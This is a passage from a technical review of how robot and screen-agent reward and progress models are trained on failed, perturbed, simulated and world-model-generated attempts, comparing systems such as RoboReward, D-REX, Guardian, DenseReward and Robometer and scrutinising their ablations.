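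The dataset also includes real failures from RoboArena, a project in which human evaluators invent tasks, run competing policies on real robots and score each attempt from 0 to 100. Lee and colleagues convert these scores to the five grades and use all the episodes, 7,337 of them for training. The full dataset has 45,072 graded examples for training, 6,232 for validation and 2,831 for testing. No original task description appears in more than one set.

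### What the negatives contribute

The benchmark measures mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and correct grades. RoboReward's 8-billion-parameter model has an error of 0.665, the lowest of the 22 models that Lee and colleagues tested. GPT-5 mini has an error of 0.691, and the base model before RoboReward's training has an error of 0.892.

General models have since overtaken it. *FLORA* (2026) reports an error of 0.554 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.400 for its own reward model, so RoboReward is now more interesting for its ablations than for its rank. Lee and colleagues ran these with the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model:

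| Training data | Error, all sources | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Successes and RoboArena | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus changed instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus changed instructions and clips | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Without synthetic negatives, training raised the overall error from 1.032 to 1.450. This is probably because every Open X-Embodiment video in that training set had a grade of 5, so the model could learn to recognise those robots and kitchens and give them full marks.

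Changed instructions removed most of this damage, but the model's error fell below its starting level only after Lee and colleagues added clips. Clips may help partly by making it harder to grade from the instruction's wording alone. Without them, an original instruction for these videos always gets a 5 and a generated one always gets a lower grade, so a model that can recognise generated wording can grade without using the video. The planning prompt asks for commands in the style of the original, which should make generated wording harder to recognise. Clips address the problem more directly because they pair original instructions with low grades.

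On the RoboArena episodes, which are the benchmark's natural failures and were graded by people, the synthetic negatives made almost no difference. The errors of the three trained versions range from 0.797 to 0.813, and the version without synthetic negatives has the lowest.

Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures cover too little, since they all come from one type of robot, and that synthetic negatives are needed for everything else. That is plausible, but results on the rest of the benchmark cannot confirm it. The low-graded examples there come from the same pipeline of changed instructions and clips as the training data, so the ablation mainly shows that training on these edits helps a model judge similar ones. Neither ablation removes RoboArena from the training data, so they don't show how well a model would judge real failures if the only failures it had trained on were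 synthetic.

The human check on the test set is also fairly light. One annotator reviewed each example with GPT-5 mini's reasoning on the screen, which could encourage agreement, and Lee and colleagues discarded the examples that annotators rejected. This probably favours clear cases that the pipeline got right, and it may also favour GPT-5 mini, which did better than the larger GPT-5 (0.811). However, GPT-5 mini also beat GPT-5 on RoboArena, so its role in writing the labels can't fully explain its lead.

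Later work gives reason for some caution about the absolute figures. *Robo2Process* (2026) evaluated the RoboReward models on the RoboArena episodes and found errors of 1.089 for the smaller model and 0.996 for the larger, whereas Lee and colleagues report 0.806 and 0.768. Differences in prompts or frame sampling might explain the gap, but it is several times larger than any difference between the trained versions on those episodes. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) measured how consistent models' grades are with their choices between pairs of videos. The smaller RoboReward model reached 57%, compared with 72% for a model trained on both kinds of judgment.

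The grades are still good enough to train a robot. Lee and colleagues used the larger model's grade at the end of each episode as the reward on two real-robot tasks. Success rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. With rewards from a human observer, it reached 75% and 90%. They didn't train policies using grades from a model trained without the negatives, so the results don't show whether the negatives contributed to these gains.

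### The right instruction and the wrong place

Changing the instruction doesn't change what the robot did, so every command generated for the cup video is paired with footage of a smooth grasp and a stable placement. The model learns to compare the final scene with the text, but these examples don't include a cup standing half on the rim of the plate, or upright on the table two centimetres to the side. In those scenes, the instruction is correct and only one spatial relation is wrong.

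"Place the cup in the bowl" comes closest, because the model has to detect that the cup's destination is wrong. But it may only need to detect that the cup is on a plate and that the text mentions a bowl. If the robot misses the plate, the text and the scene contain the same objects, so the model has to assess contact and position. Liang and colleagues draw the same distinction in their survey. In their tests on real-robot videos, none of the specialised evaluators detected more than half of the progress losses caused by putting something in the wrong destination.

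Near-miss instructions don't reliably prevent simpler errors either. In the Robometer experiments, Liang and colleagues used the smaller RoboReward model to reward a real robot as it learned. The model often gave the highest grade for unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object. Its training data contained thousands of examples in which the video and the instruction didn't match, but in all of them the robot was doing some task well.

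## Generating failures by perturbing actions, simulators and predicted videos

A developer has to change the robot's actions and let the consequences play out to show a gripper closing on air or a cup slipping out of it. These failures happen forwards in time, so they avoid the main objection to rewinding. The developer also knows what caused each failure and when, which makes labelling easier.

### Adding noise to a policy

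Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, introduced an early version of this idea called D-REX. It makes a reasonable policy worse by degrees:

1. Train a policy to copy a few demonstrations.
2. Run it at several noise levels. At level ε, it takes a random action with probability ε and its own action otherwise.
3. Rank the runs by noise level, so that less noise counts as better.
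4. Train a reward function to give better runs a higher total.

The ranking works like a preference label that nobody had to supply. If run j had less noise than run i, and the reward function gives them totals Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the loss is

L = −log [exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))]

All this assumes that more noise means worse behaviour. Brown and colleagues checked this on two simulated locomotion tasks and seven Atari games, and average performance fell almost steadily as noise increased, until it matched a random policy's. Policies trained on the learned reward beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, though in one game they did so by exploiting a known loophole. In every Atari game except Pong, D-REX also did better than an agent rewarded with one point for every step it stayed alive, the Atari equivalent of counting frames.

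A ranking shows which run is worse but not by how much. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) illustrates this with three runs at noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100%. If the first and last have fixed total rewards r₁ and r₃, the loss is lowest when the middle run's total r₂ satisfies r₁ − r₂ = r₂ − r₃. The run with 1% noise therefore scores halfway between the clean run and the random one, just as a run with 50% noise would.

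Their method, SSRR, estimates how performance decays. It learns a rough reward function and a policy from the demonstrations, scores the policy's runs at many noise levels, and fits an S-shaped curve to the scores:

σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀

Here η is the noise level, c sets the height of the curve, k its steepness, x₀ the position of the drop and y₀ the vertical offset. SSRR then trains a second reward function so that its total over each run matches σ(η). Across ten games and control tasks, curves of this shape fitted the true decay with an average R² of 0.996, compared with 0.812 for D-REX's assumption.

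On three simulated robots, SSRR's rewards correlated with the true reward at 0.94, 0.94 and 0.97, compared with 0.85, −0.02 and 0.62 for D-REX. Much of this gain came from generating the noisy runs in a better way. When SSRR used runs generated in D-REX's way, its correlations were 0.88, −0.05 and 0.65, barely different from D-REX's.

Ranking runs by noise level suits locomotion, where every step matters about equally. Picking up a cup depends on a few moments, so a shaky approach can still end in a firm grasp, while one random action as the gripper closes can ruin a smooth run. A single noise level for the whole run also doesn't show when the robot lost progress. Brown and colleagues reason that features more common in noisy runs are probably bad, but trembling is also more common in noisy runs. A reward function that penalises trembling would rank these runs well, then give a high reward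 to a policy that moves smoothly and misses the cup.

### Changing one stage in a simulator

More recent systems introduce specific errors. A scripted controller in a simulator divides a task into stages, each with a target pose for the gripper. The generator changes one stage and runs the others as planned.

| What changes | How | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp pose | Shift or rotate the target | The gripper misses or holds the object badly |
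| Gripper timing | Skip the closing command, or release early | The object stays put or slips out |
| Target object | Apply the planned poses to another object | The robot moves the wrong thing |
| Order of steps | Move the cube to the drawer before opening it | The drawer is still shut |
| Arm motion | Turn off collision avoidance, or freeze the arm | The arm hits something or stalls |

The first four rows come from *AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2024). They chose their failure types after reviewing real-robot datasets and attempts by trained policies. Their generator tries each change at each stage and uses the simulator's success check to find the combinations that make the task fail. This produced about 49,000 image–question pairs from 79 simulated tasks. The AHA model learns to judge whether a step succeeded and to explain why it failed if it didn't (for example, the gripper turned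 to the wrong angle), but it doesn't estimate progress.

Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *FailSafe*, add scripted recoveries. They shift a target by up to 0.1 along an axis, rotate it by up to 1 radian, or leave the arm stuck for a while. If the task then fails, FailSafe looks for a correction:

1. Take a pose from the failed run and a pose from the correct run.
2. Record the difference between them as a corrective movement.
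3. Replay the task through the bad pose, then the corrected pose, then the remaining stages.
4. Keep the correction only if the task now succeeds.

The dataset has 131,000 pairs of failures and corrections, but they cover only three tasks, all with cubes. The model outputs a failure type and a corrective movement, again without a progress score. The replays would still be useful for training an estimator, because each contains a known error followed by a recovery confirmed in simulation.

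In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) combine simulated and real recordings in a set of about 36,000 examples. In simulation, they perturb actions much as AHA does. For real recordings, they change the instruction, or replace the final image with the first one to show that nothing happened. They decided against adding failures with image-editing models, which they judged physically unreliable. The edits to real recordings are of the kinds described in the previous section, so only the simulated half of the dataset contains new accidents. The Guardian model also learns to check written plans for errors such as missing steps. It reasons in words before giving a verdict of success or failure.

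### Progress labels from simulator state

Of the systems in this section that generate specific failures, only *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains a progress estimator. It divides each task into reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing. It marks the boundaries between these stages using exact positions from the simulator, so nobody has to watch the videos. Grasping starts when the gripper touches the object, lifting when the object leaves the table, and placing when the gripper comes within a set distance of the goal.

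The targets rise steadily in a successful run. After a collision, a missed grasp or a fall, they decay from their last value. In a recovery, the arm hits something and the planner then finds a clear path, so the targets drop and climb again. Only 255 of the 12,481 episodes generated this way are recoveries, so the estimator is trained on far more examples of losing progress than of regaining it. The full dataset has 26,579 episodes, including recordings from three other sources, one of which is real robots.

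Another category, jitter, adds small random movements throughout a run and lowers the run's targets even if the robot finishes the task. The targets therefore mix how well the robot moved with how much it achieved, though this may be a sensible way to reward smooth motion.

Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of progress models that exact state of this kind is usually unavailable outside simulators and specially instrumented rooms. A real robot could execute the perturbations, but the labels would have to come from another source.

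### A grasp shifted by two centimetres

Suppose a robot has to put an upright pen in a cup. The pen is 1.5 cm thick, and each of the gripper's two fingers is 2 cm wide. The planned grasp centres the fingers on the pen, but the generator moves that target 2 cm sideways, at right angles to the direction in which the fingers close. The pen extends 0.75 cm from its centre and the fingers extend 1 cm from theirs, which leaves a gap of 2 − 0.75 − 1 = 0.25 cm, so the fingers close without touching the pen.

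With a 1 cm shift, the fingers overlap the pen by 0.75 cm and may lift it briefly before it slips. A 2 cm shift in the direction of closing may not cause a failure, since the pen could still be between the open fingers. Fang and colleagues therefore check every episode and discard those that don't match the intended failure. For a missed grasp, the object must stay almost exactly where it was. For a fall, the robot must first hold the object above a minimum height.

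If each of the five phases covers a fifth of the scale, the missed grasp could get any of these targets:

| What happens | Time label | Flat after the miss | Falling after the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingers arrive beside the pen | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fingers close on air | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Empty gripper rises | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Empty gripper moves to the cup | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Gripper opens above the cup | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |

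The time label gives this run the same targets as a successful run. The last column has the shape Fang and colleagues describe, though the step sizes are only examples. The flat column fits the annotation rules of Nie and colleagues, under which this miss is not a setback.

Neither alternative is quite right. When the fingers close, the gripper is still as near to the pen as before, so the robot has stalled. When the arm moves away towards the cup, it undoes the reach, so progress should fall towards 0. A developer with access to the simulator could compute progress from the distance between gripper and pen instead of applying the same curve to every miss.

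To add a recovery, the script moves the gripper 2 cm back and repeats the grasp. The target then rises from 0.2 to 0.4 as the fingers close on the pen, and continues as in the successful run.

### Failures from a video world model

Simulated scenes look different from real ones, and building them takes work. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis*, present Dream2Fix, which generates failures with a world model that predicts video from a robot's actions. Dream2Fix starts with a successful real recording and finds the moments when the gripper opens or closes. It changes the actions around those moments so that the gripper closes late, closes weakly, doesn't close, or shifts sideways. The world model then predicts what the camera would have seen. Li and colleagues chose these four changes because current world models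 can reproduce them reliably.

The label follows from the change, so if the generator moved the gripper to the right, the correction is to move it back left by the same number of steps. But the label is only correct if the video shows the intended failure. A world model trained mostly on successes might show the pen in the gripper even though the commanded action would have missed it. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) calls this kind of problem failure insensitivity.

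Dream2Fix applies four checks and keeps only the clips that pass them all:

- A vision-language model compares the clip with the original success and judges whether it shows a failure without severe visual errors.
- A second network estimates the gripper's movement from pairs of frames, and the system compares this with the commanded movement.
- A third network estimates the arm's joint angles, and the system rejects impossible positions, speeds and accelerations.
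- A tracker follows a grid of points through the clip and looks for jumps and distortions.

Two of these checks concern only the arm, so the check on whether the pen tips over or falls believably is mostly left to the vision-language model. The tracker could even penalize realistic accidents, because it lowers a clip's score for sudden motion and for changes in the distances between neighbouring points, and a falling object causes both.

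The final dataset has more than 120,000 pairs of failures and corrections. A model trained on it predicts the failure type and the correction, but not progress. Its correction accuracy was 81.3%, compared with 19.7% for earlier systems, and it recovered from 46% of failures on a real robot without further training. The earlier systems differ from it in more than their training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the generated videos contributed. To train a progress estimator, a developer would still have to add progress targets, perhaps by keeping the original time labels up to the changed action and holding them flat or lowering them afterwards.

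### How much the generated failures help on real ones

| System | What the model outputs | Generated data | Result on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | Verdict and explanation | 49,000 image–question pairs | 64% correct verdicts |
| FailSafe | Failure type and correction | 131,000 failure–correction pairs | Not tested |
| Guardian | Reasoning and verdict | About 36,000 examples, partly from edited real recordings | 78–85% correct verdicts |
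| DenseReward | Failure type and progress | 12,481 simulated episodes | Average progress error of 0.259 |
| Dream2Fix | Failure type and correction | More than 120,000 failure–correction pairs | 46% of failures recovered |

AHA's figure comes from RoboFail, a set of real-robot failures on which GPT-4o scored 57% when given five worked examples. FailSafe's model identified 91% of outcomes correctly, compared with 70% for GPT-4o, but it was tested only on failures from the same generator and three tasks.

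The most useful ablation is Guardian's, since it removes each half of the training data in turn. These are the shares of correct verdicts on three real-world test sets:

| Failure data in training | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Simulated failures only | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Edited real recordings only | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

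Simulated failures alone helped slightly on one test set and clearly hurt on another. When Pacaud and colleagues added them to the edited real recordings, accuracy rose by 7 to 15 points. This may be because the simulated runs teach the model about physical errors, while the real recordings keep it from relying on the simulator's appearance. But the combined set is more than twice the size of the real one, and they found that accuracy rises with the amount of data. They don't compare sets of equal size.

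The largest gain calls for further caution because half of UR5-Fail consists of written plans, some correct and some faulty, and Pacaud and colleagues made the faulty ones by the same method as those in the training data. On the other half, which comes from a policy's real attempts, Guardian scored 77%, the same as GPT-4o.

Only DenseReward includes an ablation that tests how training on failures affects progress estimates. Its average error was 0.131 without failures in the training data and 0.081 with them. The ablation removed all failures, including almost 1,500 from real robots and about 5,900 from another simulator, so the generated failures may account for only part of the improvement. Most of the test data also come from simulators. An estimator can lower its error on these data by learning how the targets decay after a failure, even if that decay is a poor measure of lost progress.

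On the real recordings, DenseReward's error was 0.259, about a quarter of the scale. Other models had errors of 0.48 or more, but unlike DenseReward, they hadn't been trained on this labelling scheme. Fang and colleagues don't report the real-recording error of the version trained without failures, which would be the more relevant comparison.

### Learning the perturbation instead of the failure

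A model can score well on generated failures by recognising how the generator made them. The filters make this easier. FailSafe keeps a perturbed run only if the task fails, and DenseReward discards a shifted grasp that happens to catch the object. Both rules prevent wrong labels, but they also make a badly aimed gripper almost always coincide with failure in the training data. An estimator could therefore lower its score whenever the gripper is off-centre, regardless of whether the object moved. Keeping the grasps that succeed by luck and labelling them as successes would weaken this shortcut with almost no extra work.

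A model can also recognize a scripted failure from the rest of the run. After a scripted miss, the controller usually carries on, moving the empty gripper to the goal and opening it there, whereas a learned policy may hover, try again or push the object over. Generated video has visible artifacts, such as blur around the fingers, so if successful clips are real recordings and failed clips are predictions, a model can separate them by image quality alone. One precaution is to pass some unchanged actions from successful runs through the same world model, so that successful clips have the same flaws.

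AHA's verdicts were all correct on failures that its generator made in a second simulator, but only 64% were correct on RoboFail. That drop alone can't show what AHA learned, because RoboFail is probably just harder. GPT-4o with five examples also fell, from 97% to 57%, on the same two sets, and AHA got only 70% on new tasks in its original simulator.

A better test would compare two estimators that differ only in whether their training included the generated failures. Both would score four kinds of video from the same real robot:

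| Video | What the estimate should do | What a mistake would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A grasp that misses because of a scripted shift | Stop rising | The training doesn't transfer to real images |
| A scripted shift that still ends in a good grasp | Keep rising | The estimator reacts to the shift |
| A policy's own missed grasp | Stop rising | The estimator relies on the script's behaviour |
| A policy's failure of a type the generator never made, such as a spill | Stop rising or fall | The generated failures cover too little |

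The two kinds of missed grasp should look alike at the moment the fingers close, so that any difference in the estimates comes from what the robot did before or after. None of these papers reports such a comparison.

The problem in the last row is the hardest to fix with a better generator. Liang and colleagues observe in their survey that a model judging outcomes can reject only the kinds of failed ending that its negatives cover. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that AHA's explanations stay close to the failures in its training data. Pacaud and colleagues tried to check the coverage of their generated failures by running a policy on 92 simulated tasks and labelling three failures from each. The mix of failure types was similar to that in their generated data. This is encouraging for that policy in that simulator, but a different policy may fail in other ways, and the same policy will make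 different mistakes as it learns.

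## Learning from failed attempts through outcomes and comparisons

A learning policy constantly produces real failures, but they are hard to label. Suppose a robot grasps a cup, lifts it towards a shelf, drops it and hovers over it until the attempt times out. A label based on elapsed time would keep rising after the drop, while a target of 0 for every frame would penalise the estimator for crediting a good grasp. The correct targets rise, fall and then stay flat, but someone would have to watch the video to set them.

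Labeling an attempt as a whole takes much less work than labeling its individual steps. A developer usually knows whether the attempt succeeded, which policy produced it, and whether it went better than another attempt at the same task. Researchers have built training losses from each of these facts.

### Failures as wrong answers

Two reward models from 2024 treat a failed video as a poor match for its instruction. Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Video-Language Critic*, train a model to give each pair of video and caption a matching score S. For every caption in a batch, the loss is

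L = −log [exp(S of the matching video) / sum of exp(S) over all videos in the batch]

A mirrored term matches videos to captions, and a third term penalises any fall in the score during a successful video. Failed videos have no caption, so they can only serve as incorrect matches. Alakuijala and colleagues also exclude them from the third term, which would otherwise teach the model that a failing robot makes steady progress.

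For example, if the caption is "close the drawer", the successful video scores 2 and a video of another task scores −1, the loss is about 0.05. Adding a failed attempt that scores 1 raises the loss to about 0.35, so the model can lower it much more by separating the failure from the success.

Alakuijala and colleagues created failures by replacing a demonstrator's actions with random ones 70% of the time. This produced 1,600 failures alongside 2,000 successes across 50 simulated tasks. A robot controlled this way probably moves erratically more often than it nearly succeeds, so most of these failures are likely easy to distinguish from successes. For the ReWiND comparison described earlier, Zhang and colleagues trained Alakuijala's model on successes alone, which may partly explain why it ranked attempts so badly.

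Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adapt2Reward*, start from a model that has learned from videos of people and add a small number of robot videos. They argue that an ordinary success-or-failure loss makes such a model favour the successes it has already seen and mark down everything unfamiliar. Their alternative sorts failures into kinds:

1. After each pass through the data, group each task's failed videos into three clusters by their visual features.
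2. Give each cluster a learned prefix, called a failure prompt, and attach it to the task description.
3. Train the model to match a failed video to its own cluster's description more closely than to the plain description or the other clusters'.
4. Train it to keep successful videos away from all three failure descriptions.

Yang and colleagues tested the rewards by using them to plan a simulated robot's actions. In new environments and on new tasks, the robot succeeded more often when the reward model had trained on failures. It also succeeded more often with failure prompts than with the ordinary loss. On an unseen task, the model trained with the ordinary loss gave high rewards to failed attempts. Training on a mixture of failures from random exploration and near-successes worked better than training on either alone, which fits the concern that easy negatives are not enough.

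Neither loss accounts for how far a failed attempt got. If one robot almost closed the drawer and another never touched it, one loss treats both attempts as wrong answers, and the other assigns them to clusters that have no order.

### Lowering the estimate on a policy's own attempts

Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROGRESSOR*, don't need to know whether an attempt failed. Their estimator takes the first frame, the current frame and an image of the goal, and learns from expert videos with time labels. When a policy starts training on its estimates, the estimator keeps training as well:

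- For expert frames, the target is still the time label.
- For frames from the policy's recent attempts, the target is 0.9 times the estimator's current output.

Ayalew and colleagues call the second rule push-back. If the estimator gives 0.6 to a frame in which the gripper closes beside the cup, the new target is 0.54. Once the estimator fits that, the next target is 0.486, and after ten rounds it is about 0.21. Estimates for frames that resemble the expert's don't keep falling like this, because training on the expert data raises them again. The estimate should therefore be low mainly where the policy's behaviour looks unfamiliar.

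This rule sets the target by who produced the frame, not by what the robot achieved, so it pushes down a policy's estimates even when the policy has learned the task well. This may have happened in one of the six simulated tasks, which only required the robot to reach a position. The policy's success peaked after 10% of training and its return then declined, more with push-back than without it. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that push-back was penalising behaviour close to the expert's.

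Averaged over five training runs, push-back clearly helped on harder tasks, such as opening a door or using a hammer. This suggests that it is most useful early in training, when nearly everything the policy does is a mistake. Ayalew and colleagues propose varying the factor of 0.9 during training. *ProgAgent* (2026), a later robot reward model, also uses push-back to prevent false positives in unexplored states that look familiar.

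Ayalew and colleagues used push-back only in simulation, so the same paper's real-robot results don't test it. For the real robot, they trained the estimator on kitchen videos, sometimes replacing the current frame with one from an unrelated video and setting the target to −1. They then used its estimates to weight 20 good and 20 failed demonstrations of each task. In the drawer-opening task, the estimates for good and failed demonstrations began to differ at about the point where the robot went wrong, even though the estimator had not been trained on any robot failures.

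### Comparing failures with successes

Robometer relies on the more modest assumption that a failure is worse than a success at the same task. Liang and colleagues show the model an instruction and two videos, and train it on three predictions at once:

L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ

- **L_pref** is the preference loss. If the model gives probability p to the first video being better, the loss is −log p when that is correct and −log(1 − p) when it is not.
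- **L_prog** is the progress loss, which compares the predicted and target progress bins for each frame of the first video.
- **L_succ** is the success loss, for predicting at each frame of the first video whether the task is complete.

When the first video is a failed attempt, Liang and colleagues normally leave out the progress loss, so nobody has to invent targets for it. The preference label still gives the model something to learn from. They build pairs in three ways:

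| Type of pair | Better video | Worse video | Progress targets for the worse video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different quality | A success, or the attempt with the higher human score | A poorer attempt at the same task | Usually none |
| Different tasks | A video that matches the instruction | A video of another task | 0 throughout |
| Rewound | A clip playing forwards | The same clip with its ending played backwards, or all of it | Falling |

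Both videos have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue. This matters particularly for real failures, which often run until the time limit while successes stop early. But eight frames give only coarse timing. If they cover the whole 40-second attempt with the cup, they are almost six seconds apart, and the entire fall can happen between two of them. During use, the model makes a new estimate at every step, but each estimate still draws on a small sample of the video so far. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its memory for specific past events in long tasks.

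Successful recordings with unreliable endings can also be used for preference comparisons. In some datasets, the time between finishing the task and stopping the camera varies so much that the time label would be badly wrong, so Liang and colleagues use these datasets only for comparisons.

The full training set has just over a million trajectories. About 140,000 of them come from datasets that contain failures, and nearly three quarters of those are from simulators. The recordings of real failures needed some cleaning. In one collection of autonomous robot attempts, the automatic success labels were so noisy that a vision-language model filtered out 45% of the recordings.

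How the model compares videos also affects how well it ranks them. D-REX, described in the previous section, scores each run separately and then compares the two totals. When Liang and colleagues tried a loss of this kind, the ranking score was 0.33, compared with 0.64 when the model received both videos together. They suggest that separate scores are harder to keep on a common scale.

### What preferences and failures each added

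The main ablation starts with progress labels only, then adds preferences, then failed attempts. Liang and colleagues tested the models on recordings from three universities, in scenes absent from the training data. They also ran a smaller version in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. There they trained the models on 1,709 successes, adding 1,929 failures in the last step, and tested them on other tasks from the LIBERO-90 set. The gap is the average difference between the final estimates for successes and failures.

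| Version | New real scenes: VOC | New real scenes: ranking score | New real scenes: gap | LIBERO-90: ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| With preferences | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| With preferences and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| The same, with ReWiND's architecture | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.14 |

The ranking score here is Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, 0.31 means that the model put about 66% of pairs in the right order, and 0.54 and 0.64 correspond to 77% and 82%. VOC hardly changed over the same three versions. (The figure of 0.93 for progress labels only is slightly generous. A breakdown by robot gives an average of 0.81, because the model scored only 0.20 on one two-armed robot. The average for the other five is 0.93.)

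On the new real scenes, preferences improved the ranking more than failed attempts did, even though the worse videos at that stage were only rewound clips and videos of other tasks. Some of this gain may come from the clips themselves, if the version without preferences was trained on fewer of them.

Failed attempts brought the larger gain in LIBERO, but Liang and colleagues made the failures for both the training and test tasks by adding random noise to the actions in successful demonstrations. The model could therefore have learned to recognise the noise, which would make the test easier. The real scenes are better evidence, and the gain from failed attempts there was 0.10.

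Another ablation removes one type of pair at a time. It doesn't include a version trained only on rewound clips, so it can't show how well those clips would work without the other pairs.

| Pairs removed | New real scenes: ranking score | LIBERO-90: ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.643 | 0.919 |
| Different tasks | 0.560 | 0.903 |
| Different quality | 0.585 | 0.890 |
| Rewound | 0.480 | 0.815 |

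Removing the rewound clips lowered performance the most on both tests. It also lowered VOC on the real scenes from 0.945 to 0.860. Rewinding still helped a model that had tens of thousands of failures to learn from, so it evidently does more than substitute for missing failures.

Small differences in these tables are weak evidence. The version without different-quality pairs (0.585) is nearly the same as the version with preferences but no failed attempts, for which the paper gives 0.54 in one place and 0.507 in another. Depending on which figure is right, failed attempts added between 0.06 and 0.14. But Liang and colleagues report that simulated policies learned faster with rewards from the fuller versions, so the ordering probably isn't due to chance.

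### The same data with a smaller network

Liang and colleagues enlarged ReWiND's architecture to 500 million parameters, far more than the original, and trained it on the same million trajectories as Robometer with the same progress and preference losses. It still had almost no ability to rank attempts in new scenes. Robometer starts from Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. Training on failures and comparisons apparently helps little if the network can't interpret an unfamiliar scene.

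This fits ReWiND's earlier dependence on demonstrations from the target environment. The comparison doesn't show which property of the larger model matters, because the two models differ in size and pretraining, and ReWiND's network also uses fixed image features.

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer and Qwen3-VL, a pretrained backbone, on RoboFAC, the dataset of robot failures and corrections that VLAC's developers also used for testing. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL reached a ranking score of 0.10 and Robometer 0.80. Robometer scored 0.44 even before fine-tuning, so its broad training on robot videos contributed something that 11,000 RoboFAC trajectories could not replace.

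### A preference doesn't show when progress was lost

A preference between whole attempts leaves open what the estimate should do along the way. Suppose that an estimator ends at 1.0 on a successful attempt to put the cup on the shelf. Here are three sets of estimates it could give for the attempt with the dropped cup:

| Estimates | Cup grasped | Cup lifted | Cup dropped | End of attempt | Change at the drop |
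|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall with the cup | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Level off | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Low from the start | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

All three rank the failure below the success, so they are equally consistent with the preference label. Only the first would penalise the drop under reward shaping, and the third would not reward the grasp either.

In Robometer, the connection is weaker still. The network predicts preference and progress through separate outputs, so a preference label can affect the progress estimate only through the parts of the network they share. Only rewound clips have progress targets that fall, which may be why removing those clips hurt performance so much. Robometer's direct training on when progress is lost therefore has the weaknesses of rewinding described earlier.

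Robometer missed most of the annotated losses in the real-robot tests described earlier, although Liang and colleagues show an attempt in which its estimate falls sharply when the robot drops a marker.

Comparing shorter clips would narrow down the timing. A clip that ends just before the robot drops the cup is better than one that ends just after, and an estimator trained on that pair would have to respond to the drop. But somebody must already know when the drop happened to make the pair.

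### Failed runs of screen-operating agents

Agents that operate phones and computers pose the same labelling problem. But their actions are discrete, unlike those of robots, so a program can compare two runs action by action and find the steps they share.

*ProgRM* (2025) uses this to give failed runs partial credit. Its estimator reads the task, the actions so far and the current screen. The labels come from successful runs of the same task:

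1. Group successful runs that have similar action sequences.
2. Find the longest sequence of actions that the runs in a group share in the same order, ignoring any extra steps in between. This is the group's recipe.
3. Compare a new run, successful or not, with every recipe and choose the one it completes most of.
4. If a step matches position k in a recipe of n steps, label it k/n. Give every other step the label of the last matching step before it.

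For example, the task is to bookmark an article, and the recipe is to open the search page, type the title, open the article and tap the bookmark. An agent gets as far as the article, then goes back and gives up:

| Action | Position in the recipe | Label | Actual progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the search page | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Type the title | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Open the article | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
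| Scroll down | None | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Go back to the results | None | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Scroll through the results | None | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The labels work well for the unfinished task and the useless scrolling, but not for the setback, because under these rules a label can never fall during a run. Even so, the paper includes a successful run in which the estimate drops when the agent goes back, then recovers. This is probably because a page of search results usually has a lower label than an open article, so the estimator can recognise the earlier stage from the screen. It could not do so if the screen looked the same after the agent had undone its work.

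The training set has 5,729 successful and 4,709 failed runs. Some of the failures are random actions or runs with the wrong instruction. The recipe method labels these too, so a run with the wrong instruction still gets credit for any opening steps the two tasks share. This avoids a problem with ReWiND's rule, which would give those steps a target of 0.

*ProgRM* compares two versions of its estimator with a model trained only on whether each run succeeded. One version uses recipes, and the other uses milestones built into the benchmark, which is a set of tasks in the WikiHow app.

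| Reward model | Correct verdicts on whether a run succeeded | Failed runs judged successful, as a share of all runs | Success rate of agents trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure only | 73% | 22% | 58.7% |
| Progress from recipes | 91% | 7% | 59.3% |
| Progress from milestones | 94% | 1% | 62.0% |

Partial credit greatly improved the verdicts but helped the agents much less. With 150 test tasks, the difference between 58.7% and 59.3% is a single task. The recipe version sometimes gave a high score to an agent that tapped thumbs-down when the instruction asked for thumbs-up, a small difference in actions that made the task a complete failure. All three reward models were trained on failed runs, so the comparison tests how to label those runs, not how much training on them helps.

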